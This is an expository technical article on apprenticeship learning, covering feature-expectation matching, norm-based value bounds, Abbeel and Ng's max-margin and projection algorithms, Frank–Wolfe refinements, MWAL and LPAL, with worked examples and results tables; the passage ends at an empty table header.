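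One of these agents changes state at every step, and the other does so only once. They are equally good if the reward depends only on where the agent is, but not if it also penalises the fuel used in moving. A third feature, which is 1 when the agent goes and 0 when it stays, distinguishes them, with basis values of 10 and about 0.53. With a weight of −0.1 on this feature, the first agent loses 1 and the second about 0.05. The three corners of the triangle now have basis values (10, 0, 0), (1, 9, 1) and (5.26, 4.74, 10), which do not lie on a line. Every occupancy measure in the triangle therefore has its own basis values, so a learner that matches all three also matches the expert's occupancy measure.

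*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes matching feature counts as ambiguous, because several policies can have the same counts. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the ambiguity doesn't lower the learner's value, and it gives the learner more policies to choose from. It becomes a problem when the reward depends on something the features don't capture, as with the fuel.

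The amount of information the compression discards depends on the number of features. With a single basis reward whose weight is known to be positive, the problem is an ordinary MDP. If the sign were unknown, we would not know whether the learner should seek the feature or avoid it.

At the other extreme, there is one feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Only one term in the sum for Vⁱ(π) is then non-zero, so the basis values are the occupancy measure itself, with no compression. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) also notes this for such "one-hot" features. Syed and colleagues come close to this extreme in their experiments. They divide a grid of 48 by 48 cells into between 64 and 2,304 regions, and with 2,304 each cell is its own region. The basis values then give the visits to every cell but still don't show which way the agent tried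 to move.

### From a gap in basis values to a gap in value

Let dᵢ be the learner's i-th basis value minus the expert's. Subtracting one policy's value from the other's gives

V(π) − V(π_E) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_kd_k

If every dᵢ is 0, the right-hand side is 0 for any weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that an imitator with the same expected feature counts as the demonstrator must earn the same reward under the unknown true reward. The learner therefore doesn't need to learn the weights. This holds even if the expert performs badly, so a learner that matches a poor driver will be just as poor.

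In practice the match is only approximate, partly because the expert's basis values are estimated from a limited number of recordings. We therefore need to know how large a loss small gaps can cause. We can bound this loss only if we limit the size of the weights, because multiplying the reward by 1,000 also multiplies the loss by 1,000 without changing which policy is better. Brown and Niekum make this point and fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1.

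A norm is a measure of the size of a list of numbers, such as the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) or the square root of the sum of their squares (the Euclidean or L2 norm). Each norm has a dual norm. The dual norm of d, written ‖d‖*, is the largest value that w₁d₁ + … + w_kd_k can take when the norm of w is at most 1. Whatever the weights, dividing them by their own norm gives a list of size 1, for which the sum is at most ‖d‖*. Multiplying back gives V(π) − V(π_E) ≤ ‖w‖ ‖d‖*, and the same argument with −w limits the difference in the other direction. Together these give

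|V(π) − V(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖d‖*

What we assume about the weights therefore determines how we should measure the distance between two lists of basis values. If the L2 norm of w is at most 1, the right measure is the ordinary Euclidean distance, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the L1 norm of w is at most 1, it is the largest single gap, because

|Σ wᵢdᵢ| ≤ Σ |wᵢ| |dᵢ| ≤ (largest |dᵢ|) × Σ |wᵢ|

Kamoutsi and colleagues instead let each weight take any value from −1 to 1, and prove that the largest possible loss is then the sum of the absolute gaps.

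Syed and Schapire's three driving features are all defined so that higher is better. Suppose the learner's discounted total is 0.3 lower than the expert's on the collision feature, 0.4 higher on speed and the same on staying on the road.

| Assumption about the weights | Measure of the gap | Largest possible loss | Weights that cause it (collision, speed, road) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm at most 1 | Euclidean distance | 0.5 | 0.6, −0.8, 0 |
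| L1 norm at most 1 | Largest absolute gap | 0.4 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Each weight between −1 and 1 | Sum of absolute gaps | 0.7 | 1, −1, any |
| Non-negative, adding up to 1 | Largest shortfall | 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 |

The first three assumptions allow a negative weight on speed, so the worst case includes a reward for driving slowly, which penalizes the learner's extra speed.

The choice of measure can also change which of two learners looks closer to the expert. Suppose one learner differs from the expert by 0.3 on each of two basis values, and another differs by 0.4 on one and matches the other. The first is closer if we compare their largest gaps (0.3 against 0.4), but the second is closer by Euclidean distance (0.4 against about 0.42) and by the sum of the gaps (0.4 against 0.6).

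Abbeel and Ng assume that the L1 norm of the weights is at most 1, which keeps rewards between −1 and 1 when the features lie between 0 and 1. Their bound uses the Euclidean distance between basis values, which is valid because the weights' L2 norm is never larger than their L1 norm. Brown and Niekum point out that the largest gap in any single basis value gives a tighter bound under the same assumption. If 64 basis values are each off by 0.01, the Euclidean distance is 0.08, but the loss can't exceed 0.01.

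Gammelli and colleagues limit the L2 norm of the weights to 1 and say that this keeps rewards bounded by 1. But rewards can exceed 1 even when every feature is between 0 and 1. For example, four weights of 1/2 have an L2 norm of 1, but they give a reward of 2 in a state where all four features equal 1. The paper's bound on the difference in value still holds because it uses only the limit on the weights.

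These bounds compare the learner with the expert, who may be far from the best possible driver. Brown and Niekum note that the bounds limit the learner's loss relative to an optimal policy only if the expert is optimal. They also criticise the worst case as too pessimistic, since the reward that produces it may be extremely unlikely given the demonstrations. In the table, for example, three of the four worst cases involve a strong preference for slow driving, which would be hard to believe if the expert had driven fast throughout. They instead sample rewards that fit the demonstrations and find a limit that the loss exceeds for only a small share of those rewards. This limit is usually more useful, but it relies on a model of how the expert chooses actions, which the simple bound does not need.

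### Why different basis values can always matter

A learner that doesn't know the reward weights must match the expert's basis values to be sure of earning the same reward. Whenever two policies have different basis values, some allowed weights make their values differ. Other weights can make their values equal. In the two-state example, every policy is worth 5 if the weights are 1/2 on being in A and 1/2 on being in B.

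To prove this when the L2 norm of the weights is at most 1, we choose weights proportional to the gaps, wᵢ = dᵢ/‖d‖₂, where ‖d‖₂ is the Euclidean length of d. These weights have an L2 norm of exactly 1. The difference in value is the sum of dᵢ² divided by ‖d‖₂, which equals ‖d‖₂ and is not zero because d is not zero. If one policy always stays in A and the other goes to B and stays there, d is (9, −9). The weights are then about 0.71 on A and −0.71 on B, and the values differ by about 12.7.

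Under the L1 limit, we can give the feature with the largest gap a weight of 1 or −1, matching the sign of the gap, and give the other features zero weight. When each weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1, we can set every weight to 1 or −1 to match the sign of its feature's gap. In both cases, the difference in value equals the dual norm of d. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) gives the Euclidean version, in which the largest possible loss equals the distance between the two lists. The bound in the previous section therefore can't be improved without further information about the weights.

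So two policies have the same value under every allowed reward exactly when they have the same basis values. If we know only the features and a limit on the size of the weights, matching the expert's basis values is the only way to guarantee that the learner does as well as the expert.

The weights in this proof also define the reward that most clearly separates the learner from the expert. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) call them a "witness" in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*. Many methods search for such a reward in a separate optimisation. Jain and colleagues instead subtract the learner's basis values from the expert's, use the differences as the reward's weights, and train the learner to earn more of that reward.

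### When all the weights are non-negative

Syed and Schapire assume that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as do Syed and colleagues. The proof above doesn't work under this assumption, because it uses weights proportional to the gaps, which may be negative. But if two policies have different basis values for some feature, we are still allowed to put all the weight on that feature, and the policies' values then differ by the same amount. So equal values under every allowed reward still require equal basis values.

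However, the learner only has to do at least as well as the expert, so it no longer needs to match the expert's basis values. With these weights, V(π) − V(π_E) is a weighted average of the gaps, so it lies between the smallest gap and the largest. If the smallest gap is 0 or more, the learner is at least as good as the expert whatever the weights are, and if the smallest gap is positive, the learner is better.

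No learner can be guaranteed to beat the expert when the only limit is on the norm of the reward weights. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves the norm unchanged, so for any reward under which the learner beats the expert, there is another under which it loses by the same amount. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm aims to match the expert's basis values, and Syed and Schapire point out that the resulting guarantee is two-sided. Since a policy's value is a weighted sum of its basis values, the learner can't do much worse than the expert or much better.

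A designer who assumes non-negative weights has to know whether more of each feature is good or bad. Otherwise, Syed and colleagues suggest adding the negative of every feature to the list, which at most doubles its length. A learner that exceeds the expert on a feature then falls short by the same amount on its negative, so it has to match the expert on every feature. The largest possible loss becomes the largest absolute gap, as with the L1 limit. If the designer is unsure about only one feature, only that feature's negative needs to be added. The learner then has to match the expert on that feature but can still aim to exceed the expert on the others.

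Even if we know the signs of the reward weights, we can't always find a policy that is sure to beat the expert. In the two-state example, the basis values for being in A and being in B add up to 10 under every policy, so raising one lowers the other. A policy can do at least as well as the expert on both only by matching both. The same is true with one feature for each state-action pair, because the discounted visits have the same total under every policy.

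The driving features don't have a fixed total. With γ = 0.9, a driver who never hits anything, never leaves the road and always uses the lowest speed has a basis value of 5 on each of the three features. A driver who does the same at top speed has 10 for speed and 5 for the other two. The second driver is at least as good for any non-negative weights, and better if the weight on speed is positive.

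## How does an algorithm find a policy that matches the expert?

In a small MDP, we could search for a match directly by adding an equation for each of the expert's basis values to the linear program for planning. Abbeel and Ng mention constraining the visits this way as future work, but note that exact solutions would be feasible only for small MDPs. Their own algorithm needs little more than a method for solving ordinary MDPs. In each round, it picks feature weights, which define the missing reward, and solves the resulting MDP. It then combines policies from different rounds into one that matches the expert.

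### The max-margin version

Abbeel and Ng write μ(π) for the list of a policy's k basis values and μ_E for the expert's list. With weights w, a policy's value is the weighted sum w·μ(π). The first version of their algorithm, called max-margin, starts from an arbitrary policy and a tolerance ε, and repeats four steps:

1. Find the weights w on which the expert is furthest ahead of every policy found so far. Call its lead over the best of them t.
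2. If t is at most ε, stop.
3. Solve the MDP whose reward is the sum of the features weighted by w.
4. Compute the basis values of the optimal policy and add it to the list.

Written out, step 1 maximises t subject to

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every policy πⱼ found so far, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

Without the limit on w, doubling the weights would double t. Because the limit involves the squares of the weights, the problem is a quadratic program. A support vector machine solves the same problem to find the widest gap between two classes of points. Here one class contains only the expert and the other contains all the policies found so far.

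Abbeel and Ng describe step 1 as inverse reinforcement learning because it guesses a reward that would explain why the expert behaves as it does rather than like any of the other policies. Step 3 then finds the best policy for that reward. The expert can't outperform this policy under the same reward weights, so its lead disappears and the next round has to find different weights.

### The geometry

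With k features, each policy corresponds to a point in k-dimensional space. Mixing policies averages their points, so mixtures of the policies found so far fill the convex hull of their points, the smallest convex shape that contains them. At first, the expert's point usually lies outside this hull.

Let m be the point of the hull nearest to μ_E. The best weights point from m to μ_E, and t is the distance between the two. The whole hull lies on the plane through m at right angles to this direction, or on the side away from μ_E, because otherwise some point of the hull would be nearer to μ_E than m is. Under these weights, the expert's value therefore exceeds that of every policy found so far by at least the distance from m to μ_E. No other weights of length 1 give a larger t, because the expert's lead over m is never more than that distance, and since m is an average of the policies found,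 at least one of them does as well as m.

Solving the MDP with weights w finds the achievable point furthest in the direction of w. The expert's point is also achievable, so the new point is at least as far in that direction. Adding the new point extends the hull towards the expert's point, and the algorithm stops once the hull is within ε of it.

### The projection version

The second version does without the quadratic program. It keeps a single point μ̄, which is the average of the policies found so far with certain weights, and uses the difference between the expert's point and this one as the reward weights:

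w = μ_E − μ̄

After solving the MDP for w, it draws a line from μ̄ to the new policy's point μ and moves μ̄ to the place on the line nearest to μ_E:

μ̄ + α(μ − μ̄), where α = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖²

If the expert's point is achievable, α lies between 0 and 1. The new average therefore belongs to a mixed policy that follows the latest policy with probability α and the previous mixture otherwise.

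### Three rounds by hand

In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, let the first feature be 1 when the agent is in A and the second be 1 when it goes. Always staying has basis values (10, 0), going to B and staying there has (1, 1), and always going has (5.26, 10). Suppose the expert flips a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay or go. It is in A at the first step and half the time after that, so its basis values are (5.5, 5).

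We start with the policy of always staying, which is 6.73 from the expert. The first weights are (5.5, 5) − (10, 0) = (−4.5, 5), which penalise being in A and reward going. Under these weights, always staying is worth −45, going once 0.5 and always going 26.3. Always going is worth the most, so we draw the line from (10, 0) to its point, (5.26, 10). The formula gives α = 71.3/122.4, or about 0.58, and the average moves to (7.24, 5.82).

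| Round | Weights (in A, go) | Best policy | α | New average | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5, 5 | Always go | 0.58 | 7.24, 5.82 | 1.93 |
| 2 | −1.74, −0.82 | Go, then stay in B | 0.24 | 5.75, 4.67 | 0.41 |
| 3 | −0.25, 0.33 | Always go | 0.07 | 5.72, 5.02 | 0.22 |

By now the mixture always stays with probability 0.30, goes once with probability 0.22 and always goes with probability 0.48.

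The max-margin version finds the same policies in the first two rounds. After that it has all three corners of the triangle, and the expert's point lies inside it. Mixing the corner policies with probabilities 0.275, 0.25 and 0.475 matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops with t = 0. The projection version takes longer because it can only move from its current average towards one corner at a time.

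### Why the distance keeps shrinking

Abbeel and Ng prove that each round reduces the distance by at least a certain factor. A slightly shorter form of the argument uses the angle between two vectors that start at the current average μ̄. The vector u goes to the expert's point and has length d, and the vector v goes to the new policy's point. The new policy is optimal for the weights u, so it does at least as well on them as the expert, and therefore u·v ≥ u·u = d². The cosine of the angle is u·v/(d‖v‖), so it is at least d/‖v‖.

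The new distance is the distance from the expert's point to the line along v, which is d times the sine of the angle. With features between 0 and 1, every basis value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two policies' points can be more than √k/(1 − γ) apart. This limits the length of v and gives

new distance / old distance ≤ √(1 − (1 − γ)²d²/k)

As long as d is greater than ε, this factor is at most √(1 − (1 − γ)²ε²/k). The distance also starts at no more than √k/(1 − γ), so it must fall to ε within

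(2k / ((1 − γ)²ε²)) × ln(√k / ((1 − γ)ε))

rounds. Abbeel and Ng state this as a bound of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²) times log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). It covers the max-margin version too, whose hull contains the whole line segment and so comes at least as close to the expert.

The number of states does not appear in the bound, although each MDP takes longer to solve when there are more states. The bound proves that the algorithm will finish, but it is too loose to be of much use for predicting when. For ε = 0.25 in the example, it allows about 26,000 rounds, while the projection version needed three.

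The proof assumes that some policy can achieve the expert's basis values. An estimate of those values from a few recordings may lie slightly outside the polytope, and then α can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Zahavy and colleagues clip α to this range so that the result is still a mixture. For estimates outside the polytope, Abbeel and Ng give a longer proof that shows convergence to a small ball around the estimate.

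The proof also assumes that the planner finds an optimal policy for each set of weights. If its policies can fall short of optimal by up to ε_RL, we know only that u·v ≥ d² − ε_RL, so the argument guarantees progress only while d² is greater than ε_RL. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a bound of this kind, with ε² − ε_RL in place of ε². For the bound to guarantee a match to within 0.1 of the expert, the planner's error must be below 0.01.

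Ambainis and Lim also give a version for quantum computers. Its time per round grows with the square roots of k and of the number of actions, while the ordinary version's grows in proportion to both. But the quantum version's time bound increases much faster as the required accuracy increases. Halving ε, and reducing ε_RL in proportion to ε², multiplies the bound by about 34 million, compared with 256 for the ordinary version.

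### Fewer rounds

Zahavy and colleagues show that the projection version is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956 and minimises a convex function over a convex set. In this case the function is half the squared distance to the expert's point. It falls fastest in the direction μ_E − μ̄, and finding the furthest achievable point in that direction means solving an MDP. They find the name "projection" somewhat ironic, because the attraction of Frank–Wolfe is that it never has to project a point onto the whole polytope, which can have an enormous number of corners. The standard analysis of Frank–Wolfe removes the logarithm from the bound. (Syed and Schapire's game-based method removes the factor of k instead, apart from a logarithm.)

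Their own improvement is the "away step", which directly lowers the probability of whichever earlier policy does worst on the current weights. Ordinary steps raise the probability of a new policy, which lowers that of a bad early one only gradually. The algorithm takes an away step whenever it reduces the distance more steeply than an ordinary step. In round 3 of the example, it moves away from always staying instead of towards always going. The probability of always staying falls from 0.318 to 0.274, and the distance to the expert drops to 0.03 instead of 0.22.

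With away steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). The rate also depends on a quantity determined by the polytope's shape. Zahavy and colleagues could not bound this quantity in terms of the MDP, so the guarantee could be weak for a particular problem. In their experiments on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator, away steps did clearly better than the plain method.

The max-margin version recalculates the whole mixture in every round. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) identify it as a "fully corrective" form of Frank–Wolfe, which has a better theoretical rate of convergence than the projection version. They also say that Abbeel and Ng saw this advantage in practice, but in Abbeel and Ng's published experiment the projection version did slightly better.

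That experiment used the 128 by 128 grid with 64 regions. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction, and on average about one region in ten carried a reward. The expert followed an optimal policy, and Abbeel and Ng gave the algorithm its exact basis values. Averaged over 40 runs of 30 rounds each, the distance to the expert shrank at similar rates for the two versions, with projection doing slightly better. This is compatible with the theory, because a better worst-case rate doesn't imply an advantage over the first 30 rounds, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer max-margin.

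### A set of policies, or one mixture

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies it has found has basis values within ε of the expert's. For any reward weights of length at most 1, the mixture's value is therefore at least the expert's value minus ε. At least one policy in the mixture also meets this bound, but which one depends on the true reward.

Abbeel and Ng therefore suggest that the designer look at the policies and choose one that behaves acceptably. Carathéodory's theorem implies that the designer needs to examine at most k + 1 of them, however many rounds the algorithm took. In the example, the designer would choose between an agent that never moves, one that moves once and one that moves at every step. If the true reward is for being in A, the agent that never moves earns 10, nearly twice as much as the expert.

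The alternative is to use the mixture, which requires no human judgement. A second quadratic program finds the mixing probabilities that bring the average closest to μ_E, and again at most k + 1 policies are enough. In the projection version, Zahavy and colleagues avoid this extra step by updating the probabilities in every round, as we did above.

Each run of the mixture can look very different from the expert. In the example, the expert changes state at irregular intervals, and none of the three policies does. We can convert the exact mixture into a stationary policy by averaging the occupancies, then dividing each state-action occupancy by the total for its state. This recovers the expert's fair coin flip at every step, because these two features are enough to determine the whole occupancy measure.

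### What the weights mean

The algorithm can match the expert without recovering the expert's reward, so the final weights may not be that reward. The weights describe how the expert differs from the learner's current mixture, so they can change even though the expert never does. In the example, the weight on going is positive in round 1, negative in round 2 and positive again in round 3.

Only zero weights make the coin-flipping expert optimal, so once the max-margin version has found all three corners, step 1 returns w = 0 and t = 0. Gammelli and colleagues note that a suboptimal expert can lead to this trivial solution, and they consider it a disadvantage compared with a later method that tolerates some violations of the margin. It is a disadvantage when the goal is to learn a reward, but someone who only wants a policy can treat it as the signal to stop and mix the policies already found.

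Paul Christiano offers another reading in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. He treats w as a classifier meant to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far. A high score means that a policy looks like the expert's, and the planner then searches for a policy that scores highly. He thinks "reward function" is also a reasonable name, but he prefers "classifier" because it carries fewer assumptions. Later methods use a trained neural network as the classifier.

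On this reading, the algorithm plays a game between a classifier and a learner, and Jain and colleagues also class it as an adversarial method. Christiano explains that the classifier has to consider all the earlier policies because, if it responded only to the latest one, the two sides could cycle forever. In the example, comparing the expert with always staying gives the weights (−4.5, 5), for which always going is best. Comparing the expert with always going then gives (0.24, −5), for which always staying is best, so the cycle repeats.

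Christiano also describes how the method can fail. Suppose a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the learner cannot learn how. The classifier may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A learner trained to collect stars may then score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. The convergence proof excludes this case by assuming that the learner can do at least as well as the expert for any weights. Christiano suggests that the human look at what the classifier has learned, stop collecting stars and demonstrate again. The learner could then reach the expert's point, but the expert would have to do more work.

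### Five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment tested whether the algorithm could learn a driving style from one two-minute demonstration. Of its 15 features, five recorded whether the car was in one of the three lanes or off the road on either side. The other ten recorded the distance to the closest car in the same lane, from seven car lengths in one direction to two in the other. A distance of zero meant a collision. For each style, they ran the algorithm for 30 rounds, solving a discretised version of the MDP each time, and then chose a policy by inspection.

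The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all, preferred lanes further to the right, and least preferred driving off the road. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. The "right lane nice" driver stayed in the right lane but left the road to avoid cars there, while the "right lane nasty" driver drove off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane. The last driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars.

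| Style | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right | Weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 | 0.108 |
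| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.009 |

In each pair, the first number is the human driver's and the second is the learner's. The driver's numbers correspond to whole numbers of samples out of 1,200, so they appear to be plain shares of the two minutes. The nasty driver, for example, was in collision for 140 samples, or 14 seconds. (The two right-lane drivers have exactly the same lane figures with the last two swapped, which is surprisingly neat for separate drives by hand and may be a misprint.)

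Abbeel and Ng report that the learner qualitatively reproduced the driving style in every case, and the table largely supports this. The learner avoids collisions in the two nice styles and seeks them out in the two nasty ones. The match is weakest for the nasty driver, where the learner collides slightly more often than the human but spends much less time in the middle lane. The theory allows this gap because it guarantees a close match for the mixture of policies, and the table shows a single policy chosen by hand.

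Abbeel and Ng note that the weights usually make intuitive sense, with penalties for collisions in the nice styles and rewards for them in the nasty ones. But the weight on collisions is slightly positive for the middle-lane driver, who was supposed to ignore other cars. If the weights were that driver's reward, the driver would slightly prefer to collide.

Nobody specified a true reward for any of the five driving styles, so the learner and the driver could not be compared by score. The evidence that the learner matched the driver is that their basis values and videos were similar. The people choosing among the policies knew which style they were looking for, so their choice explains some of the resemblance.

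## Can the learner do better than the expert?

A learner that matches the expert also copies the expert's faults, which is a problem for a designer who wants safe driving but has only a careless expert. In Syed and Schapire's highway simulator, a "bad" expert drove at the slowest speed and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm reproduced this expert's 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Syed and Schapire's algorithm learned from the same expert to drive at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road.

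The features, not the bad expert's driving, supply the information that collisions are undesirable. Syed and Schapire define each feature so that more of it is better.

### A game against the worst weights

With non-negative weights that add up to 1, the learner's advantage over the expert is at least its smallest advantage on any feature. Syed and Schapire therefore look for the policy whose smallest advantage is as large as possible:

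v* = max over π of min over i of [Vⁱ(π) − Vⁱ(π_E)]

We can treat the comparison between the learner and the expert as a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the learner perform worst relative to the expert. The opponent can do this by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's advantage is smallest. The value of the game is v*.

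The value is never negative, because the learner can always choose the expert's own policy, which has an advantage of 0 on every feature. It is positive exactly when some policy beats the expert on every feature at once. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the value stays the same if the opponent has to choose first, which gives a second formula:

v* = min over w of [value of the best policy under w − value of the expert under w]

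v* measures how far the expert falls short of optimal under the weights most favourable to the expert. It is 0 whenever the expert is optimal for at least one allowed set of weights. For example, a driver who drives at top speed and ignores other cars may do terribly under the true reward. But that driver is optimal under weights that reward only speed, so if those weights are allowed, v* is 0 and the theory does not guarantee any improvement.

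The argument also requires knowing the sign of every feature. A designer who is unsure of the signs can add the negative of every feature, but this makes v* equal to 0. If a sign is wrong, the learner may do worse than the expert while appearing to do better. For example, if a film director wanted a stunt driver who hits cars but used Syed and Schapire's features, the algorithm would produce a careful driver. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because they only make the estimate of the expert's basis values more precise.

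### Solving the game by reweighting the features

We could write the game as a table with a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy, but the number of columns grows exponentially with the number of states. Syed and Schapire avoid building the table by using a multiplicative-weights method for large games, due to Yoav Freund and Schapire. Their algorithm, MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning), starts with a weight of 1/k on each feature and repeats three steps for T rounds:

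1. Solve the MDP whose reward is the sum of the features with the current weights.
2. Compute the basis values of the resulting policy πₜ.
3. Multiply each weight wᵢ by β to the power Vⁱ(πₜ) − Vⁱ(π_E), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Here β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is less than 1 when there are at least two features. A feature on which the policy beat the expert therefore loses weight relative to one on which it fell short. The 2007 version also multiplies the exponent by (1 − γ)/4, which makes each change smaller. MWAL returns a mixed policy that picks each round's policy with probability 1/T.

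We can see this in the two-state example with γ = 0.9. Suppose being in A and going are both good, and the expert flips a fair coin at every step, so its basis values are 5.5 for being in A and 5 for going. A learner that always stays has advantages of 4.5 and −5 over this expert, in the same order. A learner that always goes has advantages of −0.24 and 5, and one that goes to B and stays there has −4.5 and −4.

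With equal weights, the best policy is always going. It does well on going but slightly poorly on being in A, so the weight on A rises. Once that weight passes 0.68, always staying becomes best and the weight falls. Each round of always going multiplies the ratio of the two weights by β to the power −5.24, and each round of always staying multiplies it by β to the power 9.5. These changes balance when about 64% of the rounds produce always going. Mixing the two policies in that proportion beats the expert by about 1.45 on both features, although neither policy alone beats the expert on both.

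The general proof has the same structure. The policy in each round is optimal for that round's weights, so by the second formula for v* its weighted advantage is at least v*. Freund and Schapire's theorem says that the average of these weighted advantages is at most the mixture's advantage on any single feature, plus an error that shrinks in proportion to √(ln k / T). The mixture's advantage on every feature is therefore at least v* minus the error. If T is of order ln k / ((1 − γ)²ε²), this gives

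V(π_A) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

MWAL's bound on the number of rounds grows with log k, where k is the number of features, while Abbeel and Ng's grows with k log k. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, going from 64 features to 2,304 multiplies their bound by about 47 and MWAL's by less than 2. MWAL's bound can be larger for small problems. With two features, it is about 45,000 rounds, compared with 26,000 for the projection version.

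MWAL's proof is also less sensitive to planning error. If the planner's policies are within 0.01 of optimal, the guarantee weakens by at most 0.01. The proof for the projection version requires a planning error below 0.01 just to guarantee a match to within 0.1.

The algorithm doesn't need an expert. If we set the expert's basis values to 0, it looks for the policy whose smallest basis value is as large as possible. In the highway simulator, this produced a car that drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. Syed and Schapire call this the best policy for the worst-case reward, but other policies do equally well by that measure. With γ = 0.9, any driver who avoids every collision and stays on the road has a smallest basis value of 5, even at the lowest speed, so the worst case alone doesn't explain why the car drove at medium speed rather than slowly.

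### The whole problem as one linear program

MWAL solves an MDP in every round. Syed and colleagues show that a single linear program can replace all the rounds, because basis values are linear in the occupancy measure. Their algorithm is called LPAL (Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning). It adds one unknown, B, to the planning program and chooses B and x to

maximise B, subject to

B ≤ Σ Rⁱ(s, a) x(s, a) − Vⁱ(π_E), for every feature i

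Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), for every state s

x(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state s and action a

The first group of inequalities keeps B from exceeding the learner's advantage on any feature, so maximising B maximises the smallest advantage. The maximum value of B is v*. Dividing each state-action occupancy in the solution by the total occupancy of its state gives a stationary policy, whereas MWAL returns a mixture of policies.

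In practice, the designer has only estimates of the expert's basis values. If each estimate is within ε of the truth, the learner's advantage on every feature is at least v* − 2ε. One ε accounts for errors that can lower the best B, and the other for the program comparing the learner with the estimates instead of the true values.

For the two-state example, the first group has two inequalities:

B ≤ x(A, stay) + x(A, go) − 5.5

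B ≤ x(A, go) + x(B, go) − 5

Staying in B adds to neither feature, so we try setting x(B, stay) to 0. Let g stand for x(A, go). The flow constraint for B then gives x(B, go) = 0.9g, and since all the entries add up to 10, x(A, stay) = 10 − 1.9g. The inequalities become

B ≤ 4.5 − 0.9g and B ≤ 1.9g − 5

The first limit falls as g increases and the second rises, so B is largest where they meet. They meet at g = 9.5/2.8, or about 3.39, where B is about 1.45.

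| Policy | (A, stay) | (A, go) | (B, stay) | (B, go) | "In A" | "Go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 5.5 | 5 |
| LPAL | 3.55 | 3.39 | 0 | 3.05 | 6.95 | 6.45 |

The learner stays in A with probability 0.51 and always leaves B immediately. The expert wastes 2.25 discounted steps staying in B, whereas the learner divides that time between the two things that count.

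To check that setting x(B, stay) to 0 was right, we can use the weights at which MWAL switched policies, 0.68 on being in A and 0.32 on going. Under these weights, always staying and always going both beat the expert by 1.45, and going to B and staying there is 4.34 worse than the expert. These three policies are the corners of the polytope, so no policy beats the expert by more than 1.45 under these weights. No policy can therefore lead by more than 1.45 on both features, because its weighted lead would then also exceed 1.45.

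### How much faster is the linear program?

Syed and colleagues timed LPAL against three versions of MWAL on square grids like Abbeel and Ng's, with one feature for each region. One version solved the MDPs by value iteration and another by policy iteration. The third, MWAL-Dual, used the planning linear program in each round and combined the resulting occupancies into a stationary policy. The expert was optimal for randomly chosen weights, and the algorithms received its exact basis values. The table shows the average time in seconds, over ten trials on an ordinary desktop computer, to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's value.

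| Grid | Features | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 406 | 308 | 4,953 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |
| 48 × 48 | 576 | 575 | 352 | 847 | 16 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |

LPAL was the fastest in every test. With 64 features, it was about 2.5 to 7 times faster than the fastest version of MWAL. The hundredfold speed-up appeared only with 2,304 features, where LPAL took 11 seconds and the fastest version of MWAL took 1,128. The two iterative versions of MWAL slow down because they compute every basis value separately in every round. MWAL-Dual gets the basis values from the occupancies with little computation, but Syed and colleagues suspect that it loses time restarting the solver each round.

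LPAL's running time rose to about 17 seconds with 256 features and then fell. Syed and colleagues suggest that the extra constraints may make the program easier to solve.

### Ties between better policies

The experts in the timing tests were optimal, so no learner could do better. Syed and colleagues also tested three imperfect experts in a driving simulator. Each was as good as possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. The researchers calculated the value of each expert and its apprentices under 10,000 random sets of weights.

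| Expert | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second | Expert's value | LPAL's value | MWAL's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
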